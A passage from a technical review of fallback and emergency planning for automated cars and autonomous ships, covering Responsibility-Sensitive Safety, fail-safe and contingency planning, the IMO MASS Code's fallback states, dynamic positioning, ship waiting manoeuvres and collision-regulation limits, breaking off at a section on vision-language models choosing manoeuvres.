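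As an illustration, take two cars at 130 km/h with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 190.5 m to stop and the front car 81.5 m, so the safe distance is 109 m, or 3.0 seconds of driving. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions about braking:

| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Safe distance (illustrative) | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
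| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 52 m | 1.4 s |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 82 m | 2.3 s |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 109 m | 3.0 s |
| 4 m/s² | It stops instantly | 190 m | 5.3 s |

A car that only ever brakes gently has to follow at twice the distance of one that will brake at 6 m/s² when necessary, and in dense traffic other drivers will keep moving into a 3-second gap. It therefore makes sense to base the guarantee of a safe stop on the hardest braking the car can reliably deliver, and to brake gently whenever the actual gap allows.

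When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at up to A during the response time, then must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided that the front car does not brake harder than B or reverse. They treat sideways distances similarly, and a situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. The software can calculate its car's acceleration limit separately for each surrounding car and obey the strictest, which keeps the calculation short.

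Pek and Althoff object that RSS gives no strong guarantee because it relies on other people following common-sense rules. Their own method also relies on this, although they spell out the rules and drop them for a driver who breaks them. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions and discusses what it still lacks as a full proof for a real automated driving system. The two approaches work well together, as a safe following distance from this family of formulas defines the braking part of Pek and Althoff's terminal set.

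### Driving tests

Pek and Althoff tested their method in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. The car avoided a collision in all of them. They describe three in detail:

| Situation | Fail-safe response | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| A foam car stands in the lane, and the ordinary planner ignores it | Brakes to a standstill just in front of it | 13 ms |
| A simulated car cuts in and brakes hard | Swerves onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
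| A foam pedestrian, with simulated movement, enters the lane | Swerves into the next lane, then stops | 23 ms |

The experiment with the foam car used a deliberately malicious planner that chose speeds at random and steered from side to side. This supports the paper's claim that the safety layer works with any planner, including one based on machine learning. The strongest sideways acceleration in any test was 4.8 m/s², during the swerve around the pedestrian.

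These checking times fit within the 50 ms cycle of a system that replans 20 times a second, but they come from simple scenes, and busy traffic takes longer to analyse. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff deal with this by quickly computing a rough, cautious answer and refining it if time remains. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) aims to speed up set-based checking with a neural network. The induction then holds only if the network never predicts an area that is too small, and this has to be shown.

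The experiments show that the car can compute the trajectories in time and drive them. The other road users were foam or simulated, so the results provide little evidence of how the method performs when people react to the car.

### Does the guarantee make cars too cautious?

The usual objection to these methods is that a car that plans for every possibility will hardly move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that assuming the car in front can brake harder makes the guarantee hold more often but also makes the car drive more cautiously. Pek and Althoff also acknowledge that planning against reachable sets alone would reject many harmless manoeuvres.

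The researchers recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17 km route near Munich on the afternoon of 13 March 2019. They then ran the safety software on the recordings to see how often it would have intervened. They reported the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
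| The sensors left too much uncertainty | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The software had no right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| The solver failed to find a trajectory that existed | 14 | Unjustified |
| A vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

The unjustified interventions make up about 0.9% of all checks. Over an average 23-minute drive with evenly spaced checks, they would add up to roughly 12 seconds. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Most have a cause that engineers can fix, such as the missing right-of-way rules.

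This is good evidence against the claim that the method would bring traffic to a halt, but it comes from one route, where the driver mostly had right of way. The verdicts are also somewhat generous, since a passenger might well regard braking because of sensor uncertainty as excessive caution. Counting those 18 cases as unjustified would raise the share to 1.2%. More importantly, the software never controlled the car on these drives. If it had, the car would have kept larger gaps, other drivers would have moved into them, and the number of interventions could have gone up or down.

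More recently, *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes shrinking the predicted areas by having the car learn reachable sets while driving. A set learned from how another driver has driven so far can be much smaller than one that covers every legal manoeuvre. It is also more likely to be wrong when that driver does something new, so the designer gives up part of the guarantee in exchange for smoother driving.

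### When the guarantee fails

The induction is valid, so if the car causes a collision, one of the induction's assumptions must have been false. Faulty sensing is probably the most serious problem. If the sensors miss a road user, the software calculates no reachable set for them, and the check can pass even though the planned path leads through them. A fail-safe planner that received the Cruise robotaxi's incorrect estimate of the pedestrian's position would have verified the wrong plan.

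Areas hidden from the sensors are easier to handle, because the car can work out where they are and plan as if they contain something. Regulation 157 already requires this assumption for lane changes when the car detects nothing behind it. Planning this way means driving more slowly. For example, a car that can see 60 m of clear road, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² must not exceed 75 km/h if a stationary vehicle might be just out of sight.

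Road users also break the assumptions that the prediction relies on. In the BMW tests, the software assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, a brisk walk, but someone running is faster. A car ahead that crashes into the end of a traffic jam stops much more abruptly than any car can brake, and the last row of the RSS table shows how much space the car behind would have needed. Dropping an assumption once someone has broken it helps only if enough time remains to find another plan.

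The third weakness is that the faults behind many takeover requests can also leave the car unable to follow its verified trajectory. If a brake fault halves the available deceleration from 8 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 130 km/h grows from 82 to 163 m (illustrative figures), and a plan that relied on the shorter distance no longer keeps the car clear of the vehicle ahead. Similarly, the car cannot make a fail-safe swerve without steering. A designer should therefore check the fallback against the weakest brakes and steering that a single fault could leave, or make sure that no single fault can weaken them too much for the fallback to work.

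### Planning for a particular emergency

Contingency model predictive control can prepare a car for a possible fault. In ordinary model predictive control, the car calculates the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds, carries out only the first, and then calculates again. The contingency version calculates two sequences at once, one for normal driving and one for a specific emergency, and requires both to begin with the same command so that the car's next action is compatible with either situation.

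In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019) tested this with an automated Volkswagen GTI on a snow-covered left-hand bend. The normal branch assumed a friction coefficient of 0.25, for snow, and the emergency branch assumed 0.10, for ice. As an illustration, a car travelling at 18 km/h can turn with a radius of about 10 m on that snow but needs about 26 m on the ice. The contingency controller moved the car wide before the bend and began steering early, which made the turn gentler. There was no ice in this test, so the car did not need the wider path.

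On polished ice, a vehicle with an ordinary controller followed the centre of the lane, lost grip and slid over the edge of the road. By then no manoeuvre could have saved it. With the contingency controller, the vehicle still drifted over the edge, but only by 20 cm, far less than with the ordinary controller.

The second branch raised the average calculation time from 4.5 to 11 ms. The controller could only steer, although slowing down might have been the simplest solution, and its simplified tyre model sometimes predicted more grip than the ice provided. It also heavily penalised crossing the edge of the road rather than forbidding it. The method therefore found the least bad path in a hard case, with no guarantee that the path was safe.

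In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021), the emergency branch can have its own goals, limits and model of how the vehicle moves, which makes it well suited to faults. An engineer could give the emergency branch half the normal braking power, and the car would then keep enough distance to stop even if half of its brakes failed. Fail-safe planning assumes a working car, but it covers everything that others may legally do, while contingency control covers only the emergencies that engineers have thought of.

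### A separate controller for the safe stop

Neither method works if the computer running it fails. Pek and colleagues propose storing the latest verified trajectory in separate memory so the car can still follow it after such a failure. They argue that the safety layer then needs no second computer. The car would need only a simple controller that starts the stored stop when no new verified plan arrives on time.

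The stored trajectory already accounts for everything that others may legally do before the car stops, so in principle the car could follow it without sensing the road. The simple controller still needs its own power supply, access to the brakes and steering, and a way to measure the car's movement.

It also needs to know where the lane is, at least at high speed. As an illustration, a car braking at 4 m/s² with its heading wrong by half a degree ends up 0.2 m to one side when stopping from 50 km/h, but 1.4 m from 130 km/h, which would put part of it in the next lane. A city shuttle may be able to stop without sensing the road, but a motorway car should have at least one camera or other sensor that works independently of the main computer. An independent sensor would also help if the main computer has misread the road, because a stored plan based on that reading contains the same error.

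| | Fail-safe planning | Contingency control | Separate safe-stop controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares for | Any legal behaviour by others | An emergency chosen by engineers | Failure of the main computer |
| If no safe plan exists | Follows the last verified plan | Takes the least bad path | Cannot make a new plan |
| Main weakness | Relies on correct sensing and working controls | Misses emergencies nobody specified | Cannot react to anything new |
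| Evidence | 127 driving tests, recorded traffic | Tests on snow and ice | Design proposal |

A car that must stay safe while its driver is inattentive needs elements of all three. If the main computer still works, the car can keep planning throughout the 10 seconds that Regulation 157 gives the driver to take over. If the computer fails, the stored stop has to begin at once and may last only 5 seconds. Regulation 157 allows an immediate stop after a severe failure, but the driver then takes over a car that is already braking or has stopped.

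### Simulating the options on a ship

Ships respond slowly to the helm and have fewer sharp boundaries around them than cars do, which favours a different method. *Ship Collision Avoidance Using Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control*, by Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez, describes software that simulates a limited number of simple manoeuvres, scores each one and picks the best.

*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, describes software that combines 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard, with four propulsion commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. This gives 52 options, one of which is to carry on as before. The software simulates each option with a model of the ship, including wind and current, and repeats the comparison every 5 seconds. Allowing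 one change of option partway through would raise the number of simulations to 52², or 2,704.

Each option receives a hazard score:

H = max(C × R + κ × μ) + f + g.

The software takes the maximum over all other vessels and all moments in the simulation. C grows with the square of the relative speed, so it reflects how violent a collision would be. R is larger when the vessels are closer together and when the danger is nearer in time. μ equals 1 if the manoeuvre breaks certain rules of the collision regulations (COLREGs) and 0 otherwise, and κ sets the weight of such a breach. f penalises unnecessary changes of course and speed, and g penalises approaching shallow water or land.

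With the paper's typical settings, R is 16 times as high when the ship passes at half the chosen safety distance as when it passes exactly at that distance, and five times as high for a danger one minute away as for the same danger five minutes away (illustrative). The penalty on changes also keeps the ship from switching between manoeuvres every 5 seconds, so other skippers can predict its movements more easily.

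The method compares options instead of rejecting them, so it always returns one, even when a collision seems unavoidable. For the same reason, it offers no guarantee like that of fail-safe planning. The best of the 52 options may still be unsafe, and the score does not require that a safe option remain 5 seconds later. A designer could add this requirement by accepting a manoeuvre only if it leads to a position from which at least one other option, such as turning away, stays below a hazard limit.

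Johansen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. It handled encounters with up to eight vessels, including some that changed course at random. The basic version assumes that other vessels continue in a straight line at constant speed. When the researchers allowed for errors of 1 m/s in speed and 3 degrees in direction, the ship became more cautious in one crowded crossing and stopped to let the others pass. The simulations did not cover narrow channels, traffic separation schemes or extreme weather, so the results do not carry over directly to a ferry in a busy harbour.

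A related method, the branching-course algorithm, has been tried at sea. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) explains that this algorithm also chooses from a finite set of manoeuvres, but builds them from the speed and course changes the vessel can actually make. The set has to include keeping the present speed and course, since otherwise the vessel may swing back and forth.

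In the trials reported in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019), the vessel avoided another vessel crossing from starboard. In one run it turned to port and passed in front, although the COLREGs favour passing behind. In a different trial, the radar lost another vessel after its estimated course jumped abruptly, which left a large error in the estimate. Simulating 2,704 manoeuvres instead of 52 does not help if the software has the wrong course for the other vessel.

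Wind can also change which option is best. In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, the ship was overtaking a slower vessel while two others approached from each side. The software would have ordered a long stop if its model had left out wind. But a side wind of 5 m/s would have made the stopped ship drift into danger, so the software chose two turns to starboard instead.

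## Ships: fallback states, station-keeping and other ways to wait

A side wind can carry a stopped ship into danger, so a ship needs several ways to wait for a person, and its designers have to decide beforehand when to use each one. The international framework for these decisions is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July.

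### The status of the MASS Code

The Code is not mandatory, so each government decides how far to apply it when approving a ship, and nearly all the provisions use the word "should". It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger vessels, so the small harbour ferry in the opening example would not have to comply, though its designer could use the Code as a checklist.

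Much of the published commentary quotes drafts of the Code. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) used a draft in June because the final text was not yet public. Paragraph numbers have since changed. The definition of connectivity, for example, was paragraph 4.7 in that draft and is 4.5 in the adopted resolution, MSC.595(111). The phrase about immediate control that Christensen and colleagues quoted from an older draft still matches the adopted wording, but a designer should check any other phrase against the resolution.

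The Maritime Safety Committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). It plans to re-establish a working group on an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies will report how the Code works in practice. The Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise the framework for this phase then, but IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) mentions only the working group. A binding version of the Code should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032, though DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) reports that the committee may have to revisit that timetable.

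### When a ship leaves its operating limits

In the adopted text, the operational design domain (ODD) applies to a single system or function, such as collision avoidance. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and cannot do. The envelope covers the area of operation, weather, radio coverage, traffic and the division of tasks between people and machines. One suggested traffic limit is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

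A system can therefore leave its ODD while the ship stays within its envelope. The Code calls this a degraded state.

| Condition | Meaning | Example (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | All sensors work in moderate wind |
| Degraded state | A system has left its ODD, but the ship is still within its envelope | One of two radars fails, and the ship continues more slowly |
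| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a predefined state | The other radar fails in fog, and the ship stops and holds its position |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | The thrusters fail before the ship can hold its position |

If the ship deviates beyond its predefined fallback states, a contingency plan applies, such as calling for tugs. The Code does not use the term "fallback state" quite consistently. Its chapter on system design puts the term in brackets after a phrase about continuing at a reduced performance level, which would count as a degraded state elsewhere in the Code. The difference matters for approval because only a fallback state brings special requirements.

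Designers must define in advance how the ship enters a fallback state, stays in it safely and recovers from it, and each step must be testable. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time in normal operation. Station-keeping and turning away are not independent if both rely on the same switchboard, because one fault would disable both. Anchoring would be independent of them if the anchor release had its own power supply.

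A fallback state should also not lead to intolerable risk. The Code defines this as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the threshold depends on the ship's risk assessment and on the government that approves it. The wording is stricter than the road definition of a minimal risk condition, which sets no threshold.

### Alerts, override and the approved voyage

The ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it is entering a fallback state and while it remains in one. It should also raise an alert when it detects that it needs to enter a fallback state, when it cannot enter one, when it loses redundancy, and when a critical system is about to exceed its ODD. Alerting early is the easiest way to lengthen the time budget. If the software's wind limit is 12 m/s and it warns the operator at 10 m/s, the operator may be in control before any fallback begins.

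Under the Code, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control, but it sets no figure equivalent to the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157. Each ship's operator has to set one, using the response times of its own staff. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to intervene. He wants the experience-building phase to examine failed interventions and override attempts under time pressure, as well as count accident-free voyages.

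The means of override should work immediately and be "simple to operate, independent of the systems that they control". A joystick whose signals pass through the navigation computer would fail this requirement, because a frozen computer would block its commands.

Other provisions limit how far a fallback manoeuvre can depart from the planned voyage. The navigation system needs the master's approval to use or modify a voyage plan. It should follow the route within predefined limits of deviation and alert the master if it needs to exceed them. It must also avoid collisions and groundings in accordance with the collision regulations. A ship can therefore swerve around a fishing boat, but it should not decide by itself to wait in another bay. If the best place to wait lies outside the permitted limits, the practical solution is to mark it in the plan before departure, so that the master approves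 it along with the route.

The ship's machinery and electrical power must be able to sustain the fallback states, including when communications fail. After a fire in any single compartment directly linked to ship control, the ship should either remain under control or enter a fallback state. A ship whose only fallback is station-keeping would therefore need thrusters, power and computers that keep working after the loss of a whole compartment.

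### Class guidance and the order of fallbacks

Classification societies, of which DNV is one of the largest, check ship designs against technical rules, and governments often authorise them to carry out approvals. Guidance has mostly used the term "minimum risk condition", which is not among the Code's definitions. A study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) shows how designers apply it. It describes three ships: a domestic passenger ship on a short route, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship. For selected functions, the study set boundaries at which each ship would pass from normal operation to an abnormal state, and then to a "safe(r) state", the minimum risk condition.

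The brackets in "safe(r)" are apt because a ship anchored in a busy channel is safer than one adrift in it, but still not safe. The study's abnormal state roughly matches the Code's degraded state, and its minimum risk condition matches the fallback state. A company with older design documents can reuse much of their content, but it has to check where its boundary between the two states lies relative to the new operational envelope.

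DNV's class guideline *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021) predates the Code by almost five years. It describes how to obtain approval for new designs, including those that challenge the rules on minimum crew. DNV has since used it as the basis for a family of class notations, which are labels showing the standards a ship meets. According to Ocean News & Technology's *DNV Launches Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships Class Notations*, the notations cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. They also distinguish four categories, from remote control to full autonomy, and show whether people control the ship from on board, from elsewhere or both.

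In the DNV article *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis writes that the Code sets the goals and DNV's frameworks turn them into a safety case for a particular project. He considers fallback arrangements central to that case but lists them among the questions that still need work.

The Code does not rank fallback states. The record attached to a ship's safety certificate should list each state with the conditions for entering it and the predefined response, and give any order of priority among them. It should also note differences between phases of the voyage. This is better than a universal ranking because drifting may be the simplest choice in mid-ocean and the worst in a harbour. To work out the order, a designer can use a risk assessment method that the Code refers to, such as RBAT, which DNV developed for EMSA.

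### How dynamic positioning holds a vessel

Station-keeping is the obvious fallback for a small ferry that has to wait in a confined harbour. The usual method is dynamic positioning, in which a computer continuously adjusts the thrusters. Drilling ships and offshore supply vessels have used it for decades.

```
sensors --> position estimate --> controller --> thrust allocation --> thrusters
   ^                                                                      |
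   |                                                                      v
   +------------------ vessel moves in wind and current <-----------------+
```

The position estimate combines satellite navigation, a compass, motion sensors and often a laser or radar that measures the distance to a fixed object. A filter removes the back-and-forth motion caused by individual waves from this estimate, because thrusters that tried to cancel each wave would waste power and wear out.

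The controller then calculates the force needed to bring the vessel back. In a simple version,

F = K₁ × e − K₂ × v + K₃ × ∫ e dt − W,

where e is the displacement from the vessel to its target, v is its velocity, W is the estimated wind force and the K values are settings. The first term pulls the vessel towards the target and the second damps the movement. The integral adds up past errors, which lets the controller discover a steady force that no sensor measures, such as a current. Without it, a controller that applies 0.3 kN for each metre of error would let a steady current force of 1.5 kN hold the vessel 5 m from its target (illustrative). The integral takes time to build up, so a vessel that has just switched from sailing to station-keeping may slide some way downstream before it settles.

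Thrust allocation divides the required force among the thrusters, and it can fail even when their combined thrust exceeds that force. Suppose a ferry has two side thrusters, each with a maximum thrust of 1.5 kN, one 5 m ahead of its centre and one 5 m behind. A side wind pushes with 2.8 kN, and the force acts 1 m ahead of the centre because the wheelhouse is near the bow. To stop the ferry from both drifting sideways and turning, the stern thruster would have to supply 1.12 kN and the bow thruster 1.68 kN, which is more than it can produce. The ferry therefore has to give up its heading or its position.

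IMO's 2017 guidelines for vessels with dynamic positioning divide the equipment into three classes according to which faults it must withstand.

| Equipment class | Effect of a single fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | The vessel may lose position |
| 2 | The vessel keeps position after a fault in an active part, such as a generator, thruster or switchboard |
| 3 | The vessel also keeps position after fire or flooding in any one compartment |

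A fallback that must still work after a compartment fire nearly requires class 3, which few small vessels could accommodate. It is cheaper to use station-keeping for most alerts and anchoring for fires and power failures.

Redundant thrusters do not help if the position estimate is wrong. If the satellite position falsely jumps by 20 m, the controller may use full thrust to correct an error that does not exist. As an illustration, a force of 3 kN would move a 20-tonne ferry about 7.5 m in the first 10 seconds, ignoring water resistance. Two satellite receivers can have the same error because interference affects both. At least one independent type of sensor should confirm the position before a vessel holds station near a quay.

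### How much wind the thrusters can withstand

The force of the wind on the side of a vessel is approximately

F = ½ × ρ × C × A × V²,

where ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), C the drag coefficient, A the side area and V the wind speed. The table assumes a side area of 20 m², a drag coefficient of 1 and 3 kN of side thrust, acting through the same point as the wind.

| Wind on the side | Wind force (illustrative) | Result with 3 kN of thrust |
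|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.2 kN | Holds, with 1.8 kN to spare |
| 15 m/s | 2.8 kN | Holds, with 0.2 kN to spare |
| 20 m/s | 4.9 kN | Drifts, 1.9 kN short |

The wind force grows with the square of the wind speed, so a rise from 15 to 20 m/s increases it by 78%. The vessel reaches its limit at 15.6 m/s. A forecast of 15 m/s does not guarantee that it can hold position, because the forecast is an average and gusts exceed it. If gusts reach 1.3 times the average, the average must stay below 12 m/s for the vessel to hold throughout.

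A one-knot current on the side of a hull with 10 m² of area below the waterline also takes up about 1.4 kN of thrust, again assuming a drag coefficient of 1. That leaves 1.6 kN to counter the wind, enough for wind speeds up to 11.6 m/s. If the vessel loses half its side thrust in still water, it can hold against winds of up to 11.1 m/s, provided that the remaining thrusters can also control the heading.

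In a 20 m/s wind, the shortfall of 1.9 kN pushes the vessel sideways until the resistance of the water balances it, at about 0.6 m/s. The vessel then drifts 12 m during the 20 seconds or so that a remote operator may need, and 37 m in a minute. This may be acceptable in the middle of a basin but not beside a quay. If there is room to turn, the vessel can point its bow into the wind. Its frontal area is 6 m², so the wind force falls to 1.5 kN, and the main propellers can push directly against it.

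A designer has to compare these limits with the operational envelope, because the fallback must work in conditions worse than those that trigger it, and with whatever equipment the triggering fault leaves working. Suppose the envelope ends at a wind speed of 15 m/s and the vessel can only just hold station in that wind. Any stronger wind would then trigger a fallback that no longer works. For this ferry, an envelope that ends at 8 or 9 m/s would leave a reasonable margin for gusts or a failed thruster, though hardly for both together with a strong current.

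### Why a single-screw cargo ship cannot wait in place

Most large cargo ships have one propeller and one rudder, both at the stern. To hold station, a ship has to control its movement forwards and backwards, its movement sideways and its rotation. The propeller pushes only forwards or backwards. The rudder pushes the stern sideways, which also turns the ship, and it works only when water is flowing past it. A burst of forward thrust over a turned rudder swings the stern but also moves the ship ahead.

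A bow thruster helps at very low speed, but the ship still has too little control at the stern to resist a side wind for long, and the thruster's motor may not be designed to run continuously. Many large diesel engines also cannot turn slowly enough for fine adjustments and have to stop and restart to reverse. A ship like this therefore cannot use "stop and hold position" as a fallback state, however capable its software is.

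Ships also need a long distance to stop. IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability* (2002), which apply to most ships of at least 100 m, limit a ship's travel in a full-astern stopping test to 15 ship lengths. Governments may allow up to 20 lengths for ships with very large displacement. A 200 m ship can therefore take 3,000 m to stop and still meet the ordinary standard.

If that ship starts at 15 knots and slows at a constant rate, it takes about 13 minutes to stop. After 2.9 minutes, the average time captains said they needed in an emergency, it is still moving at 11.6 knots and has covered 1.2 km (illustrative calculation). The trial takes place in deep, calm water, and the stopping distance is measured along the ship's track. Reversing the propeller disrupts the flow over the rudder and tends to push the stern sideways, so the ship may swing well off its heading. In a channel, a full-astern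 stop can leave it across the fairway.

### Other ways to wait

The alternatives differ in the equipment and room they need. The distances in the table are illustrative and apply to a 200 m cargo ship, except the one for station-keeping, which is for a small vessel with suitable thrusters.

| Manoeuvre | What must work | Sea room | Wrong choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station-keeping | Thrusters in all directions, position sensors, continuous power | A few metres on each side | Wind or current is near the thrusters' limit, or the vessel blocks a fairway |
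| Slowing | Steering at low speed | About 2 km to halve the speed with the engine stopped | A side wind is blowing in a narrow channel, or another ship relies on the present speed |
| Holding course | Engine, rudder, detection of traffic | 460 m for each minute at 15 knots | Land, shallow water or the hazard lies ahead |
| Turning away | Rudder and enough speed to steer | Up to 900 m ahead and 1,000 m to the side | Traffic or shallow water lies on that side |
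| Loitering | The same as for normal sailing | A clear area well over 1 km across | Other ships are passing through the area |
| Anchoring | Anchor release; low speed on arrival | A circle with a radius of about 320 m | The water is too deep, the seabed is rocky or carries cables, or the ship is moving too fast |
| Drifting | Nothing | Drift speed × waiting time | Land or traffic lies downwind, or waves would roll the ship heavily |

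Slowing is usually the best first step, because it lengthens the time budget and leaves most other options open. For example, a 30,000-tonne ship meets 600 kN of water resistance at 15 knots, and there is shallow water 5 km ahead. If the ship keeps its speed, it reaches the shallow water in 11 minutes. If it stops its engine, the resistance slows it and it takes 28 minutes, but by then its speed is below 3 knots and it can hardly steer.

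The need to steer limits how much a ship can slow down. When its speed halves, the force of the passing water on the rudder falls to a quarter, but a side wind pushes as hard as before. Keeping the propeller turning slowly ahead helps because its wash flows over the rudder. A predefined response should therefore specify a minimum steering speed for each loading condition and wind strength, and the ship should go below it only when it is ready to anchor, drift or use thrusters.

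Turning away often takes less room ahead than stopping. The same IMO standards allow a ship at most 4.5 lengths of forward travel by the time it has turned 90 degrees, and 5 lengths to the side by the time it has reversed its heading. For the 200 m ship, this means 900 m ahead, compared with 3,000 m for an emergency stop. Turning also has the advantage of taking the ship back through water it has just crossed. But it requires a working rudder and about a kilometre of clear water to one side, which few harbours and channels have.

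Loitering means sailing in circles or back and forth within a small area. It suits a ship that steers well only while moving, when the expected wait is an hour. At 6 knots, a circle 1,000 m across takes 17 minutes, and the ship's heading changes by about 21 degrees every minute. Other skippers therefore have no steady course from which to predict its movement. Long straight legs with turns at each end are easier to predict but take up more room.

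A ship needs no thrust once its anchor holds. The Code provides that a ship should be able to activate its anchoring arrangements autonomously or remotely in a fallback state. The difficult part is reaching suitable water and losing nearly all speed beforehand. An anchor dropped at several knots may drag, or the chain may run out and break. Anchored in 20 m of water with 120 m of chain, a 200 m ship swings in a circle with a radius of about 320 m as the wind or tide changes, so a gap that is clear on arrival may not stay clear.

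How long a ship can drift depends almost entirely on where it is. At 1.5 knots, a ship would take nearly seven hours to reach land 10 nautical miles downwind, but about two minutes to reach a pier 100 m away.

Designers can turn these limits into an order of preference for each phase of a voyage:

| Location | First choice | If the main propulsion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea with little traffic | Hold course, then slow | Drift |
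| Off a coast with land downwind | Turn towards open water | Anchor as soon as the depth allows |
| Narrow channel | Continue slowly to a wider stretch | Use the remaining speed to leave the fairway, anchor and call tugs |
| Harbour, with dynamic positioning | Hold station | Anchor |

The narrow channel is the hardest case because every option puts the ship or nearby vessels in some danger. A company may decide to keep someone ready at the controls throughout the channel. This would cost less than building a ship that can wait there safely, and the Code allows different arrangements for different phases of the voyage.

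### How the collision regulations limit a sudden stop

Under the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), when two power-driven vessels in sight of each other are crossing and risk colliding, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way. The other must stand on, which means keeping its course and speed. The give-way vessel's manoeuvre relies on this, so a fallback that slows the stand-on vessel can cause a collision.

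For example, an automated ship is heading north at 10 knots, and a second ship is approaching from its port side, heading east at 10 knots. The second ship has adjusted its course to cross 300 m behind the automated ship in three minutes. At this moment the automated ship meets a situation it cannot interpret, and slows steadily so as to stop within 626 m. When the second ship arrives, the automated ship is about 40 m short of the crossing point instead of 300 m past it. The second ship therefore passes in front of it, with a gap shorter than most cargo ships.

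A vessel with the duty to stand on may act once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must act when the other can no longer avoid a collision alone. The rules also allow a vessel to depart from them to avoid immediate danger, but uncertainty in the software is not in itself an immediate danger. Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, and action to avoid one collision should not create another intolerable risk.

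If the automation can still track the other ship, holding course until the two ships are clear of each other is often safer than stopping. This changes if the hazard that raised the alert is closer than the other ship, or if failed tracking caused the alert. Early alerts help because a ship that slows before any risk of collision exists has no duty to hold its course and speed, and other vessels can plan around its new speed.

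A fallback that changes course or speed should also be obvious to other vessels. The COLREGs require action to avoid a collision to be large enough for others to notice readily, and warn against a succession of small alterations. The advice for cars is nearly the opposite, because gentle braking protects the driver behind. A skipper two kilometres away may not notice a ship losing half a knot every minute, but can see a 60-degree turn at once. When a ship in sight of others runs its engine astern, it must sound three short blasts, so the fallback software needs control of the whistle.

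The problem is smaller in fog, because vessels that cannot see each other have no stand-on role and, under the rules, should proceed at a safe speed and slow down when they hear another vessel ahead. A ship that has stopped in fog signals this with two prolonged blasts at least every two minutes.

The collision rules still apply while a ship waits. A vessel that is drifting or holding station counts as underway, so it must keep out of the way of another power-driven vessel approaching on a collision course from its starboard side. Two red lights, one above the other, mark a vessel that cannot manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances, and other vessels must avoid it. A ship whose engines work but whose computer cannot decide what to do probably does not qualify. Its fallback state therefore has to include enough detection and steering to give way, or end with the ship at anchor. An anchored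 ship is no longer underway, and the duty to keep clear falls on vessels that are moving.

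## Choosing a manoeuvre when the danger depends on what the scene means

The planning methods described so far compare distances, speeds, depths and wind, and can fail to detect a danger even when all of these values are correct. For example, a buoy may carry a blue-and-white flag, flag A of the international signal code, which warns that divers are in the water. Collision-avoidance software registers a small buoy in open water and may accept a path that passes 5 m away. A skipper who knows the flag stays much further away, because a diver could surface anywhere near the buoy.

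Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a similar example from the road, a burning vehicle. The lanes past it may be clear, but the car should take another route or turn around. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) includes a scene with a load too high for the tunnel ahead. A general-purpose model described an unrelated risk, while a version trained to connect such clues with dangers recommended braking.

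Engineers can train a detector to recognise any one of these hazards, but they cannot list them all in advance. A vision-language model does not need such a list, because its training on internet images and text covers many things that no harbour dataset contains. It takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. Semantic Lookout, the software from the harbour test by Christensen and colleagues, uses one of these models to choose the fallback manoeuvre.

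### A fast alert and a slower decision

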